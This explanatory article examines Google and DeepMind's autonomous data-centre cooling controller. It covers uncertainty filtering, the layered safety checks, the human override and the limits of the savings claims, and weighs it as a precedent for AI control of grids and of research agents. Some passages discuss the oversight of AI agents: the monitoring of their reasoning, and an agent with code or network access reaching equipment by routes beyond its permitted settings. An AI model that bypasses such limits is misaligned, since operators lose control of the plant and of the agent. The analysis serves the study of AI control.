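# DeepMind's autonomous data-centre cooling as a precedent for AI control of infrastructure

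## How Google and DeepMind moved from recommended settings to direct control

Google uses machine learning to run the cooling equipment in several of its data centres. It developed the system with DeepMind, the London artificial-intelligence company it acquired in 2014. The version the two companies announced in July 2016 recommended settings, which human operators vetted and applied. The version they announced in August 2018 controls the equipment directly, without a person approving each setting, though operators supervise it and can take over.

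People treated the 2018 announcement as a precedent almost at once. Mustafa Suleyman, then DeepMind's head of applied AI, told MIT Technology Review that, as far as the company knew, nobody had deployed an autonomous industrial control system on that scale before. The magazine's report, *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), presented the project as a demonstration of AI's potential to manage infrastructure. How much the project demonstrates depends on what the software could adjust and what the savings figures measure.

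### How the cooling works

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a server comes out as heat. In a large data centre, water carries the heat away. Cold water flows in, warms up and flows back to the chiller plant (the chillers, cooling towers and pumps), which cools it again. At one of Google's larger sites, the supply pipe is 42 inches across.

How the plant cools the water depends on the weather. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement for big commercial buildings, which use much the same equipment. A cooling tower gets rid of heat by evaporating some of the water into the outside air, which takes little beyond the power for fans and pumps. This works well only when the air is cool and dry enough. On a hot or humid day, the plant also has to run its chillers, which are refrigeration machines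 with motor-driven compressors that use much more electricity. Engineers call cooling without the compressors "free cooling".

Operators control cooling equipment by giving each machine a setpoint, a target value that the machine then adjusts itself to maintain, instead of adjusting every fan and valve by hand. A chiller might have a setpoint of 42°F for the water it sends out. Engineers write rules, based on experience and basic physics, that determine which machines run and what their setpoints are.

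Such rules keep a building cool, but they are worse at doing so efficiently, because the machines affect one another. Jim Gao, then an engineer on Google's data-centre team, described this problem in a 2014 white paper, *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*. A small change to the air temperature setpoint in the server hall shifts the load on the chillers, towers, heat exchangers and pumps, and the efficiency of each then changes along its own curve. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so two tower fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed, on a quarter of the power. This is a reason to run more towers. Running more chillers is often less efficient, because chillers lose efficiency at low load. In one plant that Luo and colleagues studied, two chillers used more energy than one when the building needed about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is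 roughly 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed) and less than one when it needed 800.

The best settings change with the weather and the load, and there are far too many combinations for anyone to write a rule for each, so engineers leave a safety margin. Heat Pumping Technologies' *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems* describes cooling systems that supply air cold enough for the worst case all year round and run fans at high speed whatever the servers are doing.

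### 2014: a model that predicted efficiency

Gao's white paper grew out of a "20 percent project", Google's term for work that employees do on company time outside their official job. Joe Kava, then Google's vice president for data centres, describes the project in *Better data centers through machine learning* (2014). Gao studied machine learning and trained a neural network to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. The ideal PUE is 1.0. Anything above that is the PUE overhead, the energy that goes to cooling, electrical losses and other non-computing uses.

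The network had 19 inputs, including the server load, the number of pumps, cooling towers and chillers running, several setpoints, and weather conditions such as wind direction. Gao trained and tested it on 184,435 readings taken at five-minute intervals over about two years. Its average error on the test data was 0.004, or 0.4 percent of a PUE of 1.1, which is the source of Kava's statement that the models were "99.6 percent accurate."

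That percentage makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is. PUE cannot fall below 1.0, so only the overhead above 1.0 can vary, and at a PUE of 1.1 an error of 0.004 is 4 percent of that overhead. Gao also shuffled the readings before setting aside 30 percent for validation and testing, so most test readings were taken within minutes of a training reading. This made them easier to predict than readings from a season the network had never seen.

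Changing the settings at working data centres gave better evidence. The model predicted that raising the temperature of the water leaving the cooling towers would lower PUE by about 0.005. Google ran one site 3°F warmer for three weeks, compared the results with a year and a half of earlier data at similar server load and humidity, and found the predicted drop, but only when the towers ran without the chillers. On another occasion, electrical work forced a site to reroute about 40 percent of its server traffic for several days, and staff used the model and their own knowledge of the plant to choose settings that cut PUE by about 0.02.

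At this stage the software produced forecasts and nothing more. People thought of the changes, tried them on the model and then made them.

### 2016: recommendations that people applied

DeepMind's researchers joined the work in the months before July 2016, when *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced the results. The new system replaced Gao's single network with ensembles, which are groups of neural networks trained on the same task. The amount by which their outputs differ can serve as a measure of uncertainty.

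One ensemble predicted the average future PUE, and two more predicted the temperature and pressure in the data centre over the next hour. A setting might improve PUE only by letting the building overheat, so the team ran the PUE model's recommended actions through the other two ensembles to make sure that the plant would stay within its operating limits.

Press coverage in 2016 made DeepMind's cooling system sound more autonomous than it was. *Google Cuts Its Giant Electricity Bill With DeepMind-Powered AI*, a Bloomberg story carried by Data Center Knowledge, described the system as "in control of parts of its data centers". It quoted DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis saying that the system controlled about 120 variables, including fans, cooling systems and windows. Even the graph in the official announcement labels the test period "ML Control". But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data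 centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) states that operators vetted the original system's actions and carried them out. Direct control seems to have started around September 2017, when the paper's performance graph begins, about a year after the press coverage.

### 2018: settings that apply themselves

According to Google, the operators pushed for direct control. They told the developers that the recommendation system had taught them some useful practices, but that carrying out its advice took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. A system that revises its settings every five minutes produces 288 sets a day. Peter Pellerzi, a Google engineer who builds data centres, said in Google's 2025 podcast episode *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi* that if you have to adjust the knobs every two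 minutes, you "will lose your mind". Kava told MIT Technology Review that managers already trusted the earlier system and had few worries about delegating more to it.

So Google and DeepMind removed the human approval step because it was tedious. Google has not described any test showing that operators never caught a bad recommendation.

Gamble and Gao describe the loop that replaced it. Every five minutes it runs as follows:

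1. The AI, which runs in Google's cloud and not in the building, takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. The program throws out combinations that would break its safety constraints, and also those about which its confidence is low.
4. From the rest it picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it to the data centre.
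5. There the local control system, an on-site controller that works by fixed rules, checks the settings against its own limits and applies them.

Steps 3 and 5 are among eight safety mechanisms, which also include the operators' ability to end AI control at any time. The search between those two steps covers billions of potential actions, according to Gamble and Gao. A later controller by Luo and colleagues, which has a similar core algorithm, scored about 100,000 sampled candidates at each control step.

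Sources disagree on whether to call this reinforcement learning. MIT Technology Review did, and explained the term as learning by trial and error, the approach behind DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. Gamble and Gao do not use the term, and they describe a forecast followed by a choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data-centre system as a confirmed case, because no public primary source rules out ordinary predictive control. Luo and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind or Google, call their own similar algorithm reinforcement learning. The label matters mainly for what it suggests about risk. Trial and error on a working data centre sounds alarming, but a rule that discards low-confidence settings leaves limited room for it. Some room probably remains, since the controller that Luo and colleagues built occasionally tries a setting partly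 to learn from it, and Google's may have done the same.

Some of the system's settings surprised the people watching it. It spread the cooling load over more equipment than operators habitually used. Gao's 2014 white paper had already derived this approach for cooling towers from the fan laws, but it evidently had not become standard practice. The system also sometimes reduced the flow of water that draws heat out of the cooling system, when conventional logic was to increase it, as Gao told Trellis for *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*. *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (Structured Cabling News, 2018) reports that during a tornado watch in the Midwest, the system changed one plant's settings in a way that operators found counterintuitive but that, on a closer look, saved energy under those conditions. Pellerzi described watching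 the system, which had taken in the weather forecast for two hours ahead, turn down a chiller for no obvious reason, then raise the fan and pump speeds slightly to get the same cooling for less power.

Google chose to publicise an example from winter. Dan Fuenffinger, a data-centre operator, said the AI had learned to use the cold weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. In the 2014 finding, warmer water had saved energy. Both results can be true because colder water takes more fan power at the towers but makes any running chillers more efficient. Luo and colleagues later saw this trade-off in their own trials. Which effect is larger depends on the day, but a fixed rule has to favour one of them.

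These stories come from Google's own staff and naturally describe surprises that turned out well. They also point to a difficulty with supervision, because an operator who has learned that odd-looking settings usually save energy has less reason to step in when the next one looks odd.

### What the savings figures measure

Evans and Gao reported in 2016 that the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent, which amounted to a 15 percent reduction in PUE overhead. They wrote "up to 40 percent" at the top of their announcement and "consistently" 40 percent further down. Both figures come from a test on one live data centre, where PUE dropped when the team turned the recommendations on and jumped back when they turned them off. The site reached the lowest PUE it had ever recorded.

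The two percentages describe one saving measured against two different totals, so together they reveal how big the cooling bill was. If cooling made up a share *c* of the overhead, then

0.40 × *c* = 0.15, which gives *c* = 0.375.

Cooling was about 37.5 percent of the site's overhead. The rest was electrical losses and other things that a cooling controller cannot reduce.

Evans and Gao did not publish the site's PUE, so calculating the saving as a share of total energy requires an assumed value. At a PUE of 1.12, the 2013 average for Google's data centres, every 100 units of computing energy require 12 units of overhead, including 4.5 for cooling. A 40 percent cut in cooling energy saves 1.8 units, which reduces the overhead by 15 percent, to 10.2 units. Total energy falls from 112 units to 110.2, or by about 1.6 percent.

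The 1.6 percent saving in total energy is small compared with the 40 percent cut in cooling energy, partly because Google's buildings were already efficient. At a PUE of 1.56, the industry average Google cites in *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*, the same 15 percent cut in overhead would lower total energy use by 5.4 percent. Even so, Google used about 4.4 million megawatt-hours in 2014, so a 1.6 percent saving across the whole company would have been about 70,000 megawatt-hours a year. But Jonathan Koomey, a specialist in data-centre energy, told MIT Technology Review that cooling was only around 10 percent of a centre's energy use and that the possibilities on the computing side were ten times bigger.

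The 2018 figures use a different measure, kW/ton, which is the power needed per unit of cooling delivered, so lower is better. Gamble and Gao reported that direct control began with a 12 percent improvement over the historical baseline and reached around 30 percent after nine months. They attributed the rise to more training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the period on their graph. They may well be right, but the same months included a winter, when the operators saw the colder-water technique, and the published curve does not separate the effect of learning from that of the weather.

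The difference between the 40 percent saving under recommendations and the 30 percent saving under direct control doesn't show how much was lost by making the system autonomous, because the two figures measure different things. Gamble and Gao do say that they deliberately held the new system to a narrower operating range, which gave up some savings. But the 40 percent is a cut in energy use at one site, compared with the same plant when the recommendations were switched off. The 30 percent is an average across several data centres, and it compares energy used per unit of cooling with past performance. Suppose a plant delivers 1,000 tons of cooling at 0.5 kW/ton and so draws 500 kilowatts. A 30 percent improvement brings it to 0.35 kW/ton. If the servers meanwhile get busier and need 1,200 tons, the plant draws 420 kilowatts, only 16 percent less than before.

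The baseline is also uncertain. Gamble and Gao define it as performance "before AI control", which could include months when operators were already applying the AI's recommendations. If so, the 30 percent comes on top of the earlier savings, and direct control did better than the recommendations had. Otherwise, the 30 percent is the whole gain. Running both modes on the same plant in similar weather would show whether direct control does better, but Google has not published such a test.

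## The case for the precedent: tight limits, repeated checks and a human override

The case for treating the cooling system as a precedent depends on how Google and DeepMind removed the human approval step, not on the exact savings figure. They did this only after operators had worked with the software's advice for roughly a year. Even then, they restricted the software to a narrow range of settings, checked every setting twice and let operators switch it off at any time. Hardly any of this is specific to chilled water, so supporters can argue that if it worked for cooling, the people who run a factory or a power grid could do the same.

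### What the stages and the narrow range achieve

When the system only gave advice, a bad recommendation did no harm as long as an operator spotted it. Google's staff could see what the software proposed for their own plant and weather before it controlled the cooling. Testing on old data can't provide quite the same evidence, because old records show only what happened under the settings people chose.

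Human approval also had a drawback besides tedium. VentureBeat reported that Dan Fuenffinger, the operator who described the winter example, said automation allowed finer adjustments at shorter intervals "while making fewer mistakes". He presumably meant the slips people make when carrying out instructions by hand all day. Google has not published error counts for manual or automated operation, so this is one employee's impression, though a believable one.

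The narrow range protects the plant even when the AI is wrong. If operators would accept every setting in the range, a bad choice wastes some electricity but does little other harm. The neural networks also have the most data on settings close to the plant's usual ones, so their predictions should be most accurate there. Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range as the technology matured, applying the staged approach to the limits too. They give no figures for its width.

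Limiting each setting doesn't rule out every bad combination, though. A water temperature near the top of its permitted range and a pump speed near the bottom of its range might together leave the servers too hot. Other safeguards have to catch such cases.

### The eight mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. They don't always explain what each one is for, but the purposes are fairly easy to infer.

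| Mechanism | What it does | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards settings in which the AI has low confidence | A setting that looks good only because the prediction is wrong |
| Two-layer verification | Checks settings in the cloud and again at the data centre | A bug or a missing limit in one of the two places |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for violations of the safety constraints during AI control | A setting that passes both checks and still turns out badly |
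| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software in contact with the plant | A lost connection, or decisions based on old readings |
| Automatic failover | Puts the system into a neutral state after a violation | An operator who is slow to notice the problem |
| Smooth transfer | Makes the change gradual when AI control ends | A sudden jump in settings that disturbs the plant |
| Backup rules | Let the ordinary on-site controls take over | A plant with nothing to run it once the AI is off |
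| Human override | Gives an operator's command priority over the AI's | A problem that nobody thought to write a limit for |

Uncertainty estimation matters more here than it would for a system that only made forecasts. Even if the networks' errors are small on average, a few of the billions of possible combinations will have large errors, and some of those errors will make a poor setting appear to use little energy. A search for the lowest predicted energy use will tend to pick those settings. A better search is more likely to find them, so it has a greater need for some way to distinguish real savings from prediction errors.

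The two layers of verification use separate lists of limits. Data-centre operators write the list that the cloud software applies, and the local control system has its own. The local check doesn't rely on the neural networks, so it should still work if the cloud software sends faulty instructions. Neither check can catch a permitted setting that has a bad effect half an hour later, so the plant also needs monitoring and failover.

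Smooth transfer matters because cooling equipment copes badly with abrupt changes. In one of the buildings that Luo and colleagues worked on, a rule prevented the chillers from turning on and off more than once every two hours. A fallback that suddenly reversed all the AI's choices could create a new problem while fixing the first.

The best argument for keeping a human override also comes from Luo and colleagues, who found that a facility manager can easily tell whether something is wrong in a particular situation but has great difficulty listing every such situation in advance. Seven of the mechanisms depend on limits and procedures already written down, so the override is for situations they don't cover. To help operators use it, Google's system shows them how confident the AI is in its proposed changes, according to *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*. Electronics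 Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2* (2018) suggested that a supervising engineer could ease some of the fears stakeholders might have, but a person may not be able to stay alert while watching a system that rarely fails.

Several of Google's eight safety mechanisms presumably rely on the same sensors, so a single fault could get past more than one of them. If two unrelated checks each missed one bad setting in 100, together they would miss only one in 10,000, but checks that share a sensor could miss the same bad settings. Luo and colleagues found that some sensors in their buildings' data were stuck on a single value. A stuck thermometer could cause errors in the predictions, the monitoring and the backup rules at the same time.

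### How the software rejects a risky setting

Gamble and Gao don't publish the data-centre system's algorithm. The closest public description is of BCOOLER, a controller that Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane tested in two commercial facilities. Its core algorithm is similar to the one Google uses in its data centres, so the details below are a good guide to that system but may not match it exactly.

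BCOOLER had 59 action constraints, which limit what the AI may set, and 24 observation constraints, which limit what a sensor may read later. An action constraint might cap a chiller's setpoint at 42°F, which the program can guarantee by never proposing anything higher. An observation constraint might require a water temperature to stay at or below 45°F, which the program can respect only if it correctly predicts what its settings will do.

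BCOOLER makes its predictions with an ensemble of ten neural networks. They have the same design and learn from the same records, but each starts from different random weights and receives the data in a different order. For each candidate combination of settings, the networks predict the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes and the highest (or lowest) value that each constrained sensor will reach. The ten predictions should be close together when the records include plenty of similar situations, and they tend to scatter when the records include few. BCOOLER measures this scatter by the standard deviation of the predictions, or spread.

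For an upper limit, a candidate survives only if

average prediction + α × spread ≤ limit,

where α determines how cautious the rule is. Luo and colleagues set it to 1.

For example, if the networks predict an average peak temperature of 44.2°F for a candidate, with a spread of 0.5°F, the sum is 44.7°F and the candidate passes the 45°F limit. If another candidate has the same average but a spread of 1.2°F, the sum is 45.4°F, and BCOOLER drops it only because the networks disagree more about it. With that much disagreement, the average prediction would have to be 43.8°F or lower to pass.

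This is a fairly modest safety margin. If prediction errors followed a bell curve with the spread as its standard deviation, the first candidate would have about a 5 percent chance of exceeding 45°F, the second about 25 percent, and one that only just passed 16 percent. The true chances could be higher, since ten networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same direction. A larger α would make breaches rarer but would also reject more energy-saving settings. Luo and colleagues could accept some risk because the buildings could tolerate small violations of the observation constraints. An industry that can't tolerate them would need a stricter rule or better predictions.

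Spread also affects which of the remaining candidates BCOOLER chooses. It normally adds the spread to the predicted energy use and picks the lowest total. Suppose one setting has a predicted power use of 500 kilowatts with a spread of 10, and another has 490 kilowatts with a spread of 30. The totals are 510 and 520, so BCOOLER picks the first setting, giving up a possible saving of 10 kilowatts because the second prediction is less certain.

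About 5 percent of the time, BCOOLER does the reverse and subtracts the spread. In the example, the totals become 490 and 460, which favours the uncertain setting. It then chooses at random among the remaining settings, with better odds for those that score well. BCOOLER makes a decision every five minutes, so this happens about 14 times a day. A controller that always chose the settings with the most certain predictions would never collect the data needed to show whether others were better, and the records from the building's old rules were too repetitive to show it.

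Even these experimental choices must first pass the temperature filter and every other constraint, so they mostly risk wasting electricity and pose much less risk to the building's temperature. Google's system may be stricter, since it discards low-confidence settings outright, while BCOOLER would keep a very uncertain setting if the predicted temperature were far enough below the limit.

The candidates BCOOLER generates include many small changes to the current settings and only a few large ones. Luo and colleagues did this so that the controller could make fine adjustments, but this mix probably also makes abrupt changes less common.

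### How control changes hands

In the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, the ordinary on-site rules run the plant by default. The AI controller, BCOOLER, can send settings, but the plant ignores them until an operator switches AI control on. Even then, the building's own management system checks each instruction and can alter it before passing it to the equipment.

AI control ended automatically if BCOOLER violated a constraint by more than a tolerated amount. It also ended if the software failed to produce any settings, either because of a bug or because no candidate could satisfy all the constraints. The latter did happen in practice, and Luo and colleagues had the program return control to the on-site rules rather than relax a limit. The developers or Trane could also switch the AI off by hand if they were uncomfortable with its choices.

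Either software or a person can end AI control, but only a person can restart it. This is perhaps the most useful part of the design to copy, because a system that turned itself back on after every fault could keep making the same mistake.

When BCOOLER stops controlling the cooling, the building goes back to the rules it used before, so the owner loses only some savings until an operator restores AI control. The precedent therefore applies most directly to places that already have working automatic controls, and less to a plant that nobody could run without the AI.

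Luo and colleagues designed BCOOLER to be reused at other facilities. Each facility has its own configuration, which lists the sensors, the available settings, the goal and the constraints. Engineers can write a new configuration for another building without replacing the core algorithm. The selection rule could also limit a pressure or a voltage instead of a temperature, provided that the networks can predict it and somebody knows where the limit should be.

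### Who has drawn the wider lesson

Most public advocates of extending the cooling work to other infrastructure were at DeepMind or Google, and they started before the AI directly controlled anything. At the Wired 2016 conference in London, Mustafa Suleyman said DeepMind was thinking about extending the work to the national grid and other large infrastructure with "the same characteristic", according to Business Insider's *Alphabet's DeepMind just hinted at another huge commercial opportunity*. The energy news site Current± quotes him as saying at a conference that November that DeepMind's algorithms were "inherently general" and should perform similarly elsewhere, "provided we have access to the controls".

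That argument is about savings, and access to the controls is only a detail in it. Gamble and Gao made the safety argument in 2018, when they set out the eight mechanisms and wrote that data centres were "just the beginning", with other industrial settings to follow in the long term. Suleyman and Kava commented that year on Google's own plants, where Kava thought the system could save millions of dollars. Neither explained why the same safeguards would be enough for plants owned by others.

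The most ambitious proposal was for Britain's electricity grid. In March 2017 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told the Financial Times that the company was in early talks with National Grid, which balanced the country's electricity supply and demand. He said it would be "amazing" to save 10 percent of the country's energy use through optimisation, without new infrastructure, according to Environment+Energy Leader's *DeepMind and National Grid in Talks to Use AI* (2017). Current± also quotes him as saying he saw no reason not to think of a whole national grid in the same way as a data centre.

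The 10 percent was a hope, and the cooling results don't offer much support for it, since the saving was probably only about 1.6 percent of a site's total energy. Readers at the time could easily have thought otherwise, because both Business Insider and Current± reported that DeepMind had cut the data centres' total electricity use by 15 percent, when that was only the cut in overhead. The mistaken figure would have made a 10 percent saving for a whole country sound almost cautious rather than very optimistic.

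The talks were more modest than the headline number. A DeepMind spokesperson said they were in the "very earliest stages" and that nobody had discussed concrete proposals, according to ITPro's *DeepMind discusses AI with the National Grid*. The main idea was to predict peaks in supply and demand so that the grid could use more renewable energy, as Utility Dive also reported. This would have been forecasting, which is how Google's cooling project started in 2014. The talks don't appear to have led to a working system.

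Hassabis has since become more optimistic about grids. In an April 2026 interview, transcribed in Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis why AGI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, he said national grids could probably become 30 to 40 percent more efficient.

Another part of Google's parent company, Alphabet, is now working on Britain's grid. In September 2025, Latief's *UK's NESO partners with Alphabet's Tapestry on Grand Optimiser project* reported that the National Energy System Operator (NESO) had partnered with Tapestry, an energy project at Alphabet's innovation lab X. The partnership aims to improve dispatch, the process of telling power stations, wind farms and batteries how much electricity to supply. NESO's *The Volta programme* lists the project's deliverables as an overall design, a system architecture, a development plan and a mock-up of the interface. The wider programme includes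 a separate project on verification and validation.

NESO does not cite the cooling system as a model there, but its approach so far is closer to Google's use of AI recommendations in 2016 than to the direct control of 2018. Slides by Woodhouse (2026) describe tools that would improve forecasts and help control-room staff make dispatch decisions.

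## The case against the precedent: a narrow task and a forgiving plant

The safety objections are mostly about how far the cooling system's success applies to other AI systems and other infrastructure, rather than whether it worked. They are drawn from the published facts about the system, not from a well-known critic. Jonathan Koomey did criticise the project, but on the grounds that computing offered much bigger savings than cooling.

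### Choosing settings is a narrow task

Gamble and Gao mention billions of potential actions, which makes the software sound freer than it was. A plant with ten settings that can each take ten values has ten billion possible combinations, but an engineer can restrict every setting with 20 limits, an upper and a lower one for each. An eleventh setting would multiply the combinations by ten and add only two limits. Some permitted combinations may still be bad, but the software can't write a program or contact anybody, so the worst it can do is run the cooling equipment badly.

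A general-purpose agent, an AI model that plans and uses tools such as a code editor, has no such list of options, and nobody can set upper and lower limits for the programs it writes.

Google DeepMind now uses agents like this in its own research. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of the lab in August 2026, discussed the work that November on the company's podcast (*Gemini and the path to AGI*, listed by Moon FM, 2026). Agents control part of the computing power for developing the next versions of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and use it to run experiments, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). They also choose the experiments and manage the budgets, according to Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026). Google has not disclosed how much computing power they control. Kavukcuoglu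 said the lab was still far from having AI develop successive generations of models without people.

The agents seem to have followed the same path as the cooling system, since Faisal writes that they no longer just suggest experiments or help interpret results. But he describes a very different safeguard, in which DeepMind deliberately doesn't reward the agents' written reasoning during training. Schock (2026) explains in *Deepmind* that the idea is to keep the reasoning more honest by not training it to please, so people can check an agent's intentions before it acts.

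The equivalent check in the cooling system compares a number with a limit, which a simple program can do 288 times a day. Checking an agent's reasoning means judging whether a plan written in ordinary language is a good idea. This works only if the text reflects what the agent will do and a person or another program reads it carefully. According to Faisal, Kavukcuoglu did not specify in his podcast account which experiments still need approval or how often people review the agents' work. The cooling system's record is therefore very weak evidence that the agents are safe.

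A supporter of the precedent can answer that the narrowness is the part worth copying. Engineers could let a general-purpose agent run a cooling plant but allow it to send only those ten settings, with the local control system checking each one. The agent couldn't push a chiller's setpoint past the limit, whatever it planned. Some action constraints also carry over to research agents, such as a quota on computing power, which the hardware can enforce.

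Limiting an agent's actions works well when the job is to choose a few numbers. It works much less well for research, because an experiment can stay within its quota and still produce a model with a dangerous flaw. The limits on the ten settings also protect the plant only if those settings are the agent's only connection to it, and an agent that can write code and use a network might find another.

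Official guidance is also more cautious about general-purpose models. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. The agencies advise against using large language models, the technology behind most general-purpose agents, to make safety decisions in these systems.

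### Cooling gives people time to recover

Water takes a lot of heat to warm up, so a cooling plant can usually recover from a bad setting. Suppose a plant has to remove 3,500 kilowatts of heat (about 1,000 tons of cooling) and its pipes hold 40 cubic metres of water, which takes about 46 kilowatt-hours to warm by 1°C. If a bad setting leaves the plant 5 percent short of the cooling it needs, the surplus 175 kilowatts of heat warms the water by 1°C in about 16 minutes. The software makes three more decisions in that time, and the monitoring has a good chance to end AI control.

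The plant tolerates errors only up to a point. If it stopped cooling altogether, the water would warm by 1°C in about 48 seconds. The AI's narrow range of settings should make a total loss of cooling unlikely.

An electricity grid has much less slack than a data centre's cooling plant. Supply has to match demand continuously, and any mismatch shifts the frequency of the current, which Britain's system operator must normally keep within 1 percent of 50 hertz. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a British transmission line, and an offshore wind farm and a gas power station both lost output almost at once. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz in under 80 seconds. Automatic equipment cut off about a million customers to protect everyone else, according to the energy regulator Ofgem's report. A controller that read its sensors every five minutes could have missed the whole fall.

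Failures on a grid can also spread. When one line shuts down, its power shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload and shut down too. On 14 August 2003, such a cascade cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, according to the two countries' joint task force. Switching from an AI back to the old rules can usually make a cooling plant's water cold again, but after a blackout it would only stop further bad decisions, not restore power.

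A mistake by an AI would also harm different people on a power grid than in a data centre. Google owns the plant, the servers and the software, so it bears most of the losses from its own mistakes and has a strong reason to be careful. An outage would also hurt Gmail users and companies that rent Google's computers, but Google can move some of that work to other sites. Households can't switch to another grid during a power cut, and they haven't agreed to let an AI control theirs.

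However, some of the jobs involved in running a grid are slow. Operators forecast demand a day ahead, schedule power stations and plan maintenance, which leaves time for rules or people to check an AI's proposals. Automatic equipment already handles the jobs that take seconds, as it did in 2019, and there is no need to give those to a neural network. A grid operator could therefore use an AI for scheduling and leave the protective equipment unchanged, much as Google kept its local control system in place.

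This answer makes the precedent useful for some grid work, but a schedule can still leave the grid with too little reserve when a power station fails. Large blackouts are rare, so the AI would have few examples to learn from. An ensemble might detect unfamiliar conditions and reject its own proposals, but somebody would still have to decide which power stations to run.

In 2016, Evans and Gao suggested applications that resemble cooling much more closely, including making power plants more efficient, reducing the energy and water that semiconductor factories use, and increasing factory output. Each involves equipment with setpoints and an owner who loses money when the equipment runs badly. The precedent is probably strongest for these applications, though a chemical reaction or a boiler can go wrong faster than a tank of water.

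The law only loosely reflects this difference in stakes. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Data centres and grids therefore fall into the same category. The classification depends on whether the AI does a safety job, and the Act's preamble gives fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example.

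Google's cooling AI is meant to save energy, and a separate controller helps protect the servers, so the AI may well fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. But it could still qualify, because the Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, and overheating can endanger the servers. A scheduling AI for a national grid could raise the same legal question, even though its mistakes might affect millions of people.

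### An operator has to notice the problem

Google's operators can switch the AI off at any time, but they need a reason to do so. During the tornado watch, it chose settings that looked odd to them and made sense only after a closer look, according to Structured Cabling News's brief summary of a Data Center Knowledge story. The settings had probably taken effect by then, since the system doesn't wait for approval. If the closer look took an hour, the software made another 12 decisions in that time.

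Dangerous settings could have looked just as odd, so the operators couldn't tell from a first impression whether these were safe. Working it out took time that a faster-moving system might not have allowed. One short second-hand account can't show how often this happens, but the problem is likely to come up wherever people use an AI because it finds settings they wouldn't have chosen.

Operators of a cooling plant can afford to reject settings they don't understand. If the AI saves 150 kilowatts, going back to the old rules for an hour wastes 150 kilowatt-hours, which costs perhaps $15. If only one odd-looking setting in 1,000 were harmful, an operator who switched the AI off for an hour each time one appeared would spend about $15,000 for each harmful setting avoided. That could be worth paying to keep a hall full of servers from overheating.

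So Google can tell its operators to switch the AI off first and investigate later. They may stop doing this, though, once enough odd settings have turned out well. The policy is also harder to justify where the fallback is expensive or risky. A grid operator who throws out a schedule at the last minute may have to pay other power stations to start up, and might make a shortage worse.

None of this helps if the operator doesn't know something is wrong. According to the joint task force, alarm software failed at an Ohio electricity company before the 2003 blackout, and the control-room staff didn't notice for more than an hour. They had the authority to act, and they had enough time for much of the afternoon. Google's continuous monitoring and automatic failover are meant for this situation, but they depend on working sensors and well-chosen limits.

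The AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Google's design clearly provides an off switch. A good test of the other requirements would be to plant faults in a simulator and time how quickly experienced operators respond, but Google has published no such results.

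### The public record is thin

Gamble and Gao wrote in 2018 that the system was operating "safely and dependably". They didn't say how often operators had overridden it, or how often it had failed over to the old rules or violated a constraint. They also didn't give the number of data centres or the hours each had spent under AI control. Their description would fit a system that never failed over as well as one that failed over every week and recovered smoothly, and another company would want to know which it was getting.

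Even a perfect record would have proved less in 2018 than it might seem. If a plant has no serious incidents in *T* years, and incidents strike at random at a steady rate, then the highest rate consistent with the record, at 95 percent confidence, is about

3 / *T* incidents a year.

If Google had run five plants for the nine months on its graph, that would be 3.75 plant-years, and a record with no serious incidents would still be consistent with a rate as high as 0.8 per plant per year. Eight years without a serious incident at all five plants would lower that limit to 0.075, or about one incident per plant every 13 years. Google may have collected this stronger evidence by now, but it hasn't published it.

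The technical details are also missing. In 2016 Evans and Gao promised to explain their method in an "upcoming publication" so that other operators could benefit, but a full account of that system does not seem to have appeared. The nearest thing from Google in the next few years was *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (2018), which Lu, Ryu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. That paper deals with a different part of the building. It reported that the team's software learned to regulate the temperature and airflow on a server floor safely in a few hours. This supports the claim that learning software can handle cooling, but it does not fill the gaps in the record of the chiller-plant system.

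Other people have overstated the results. Evans and Gao reported a 15 percent cut in PUE overhead at one live data centre. Business Insider's *Google is using DeepMind's AI to slash its enormous electricity bill* also referred to a single data centre, but reported a 15 percent cut in PUE itself. That would lower a PUE of 1.12, Google's average, to 0.95, which is impossible because a building can't use less energy than the computers inside it.

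DNV's *DeepMind AI Proves Efficient in Managing Data Center Power* went further and reported a 15 percent reduction in "data center power". At a PUE of 1.12, everything except computing accounts for only 10.7 percent of the total, so even eliminating all of it would not save 15 percent. Priestley, in *Google uses DeepMind AI for Autonomous Data Centre Cooling*, quotes a projected 15 percent cut in the energy used each year by "the entire data centre fleet". He attributes the words to DeepMind, so the mistake may not have been his. Fifteen percent of Google's 2014 electricity use would be 660,000 megawatt-hours a year, over nine times the saving that the actual result would suggest.

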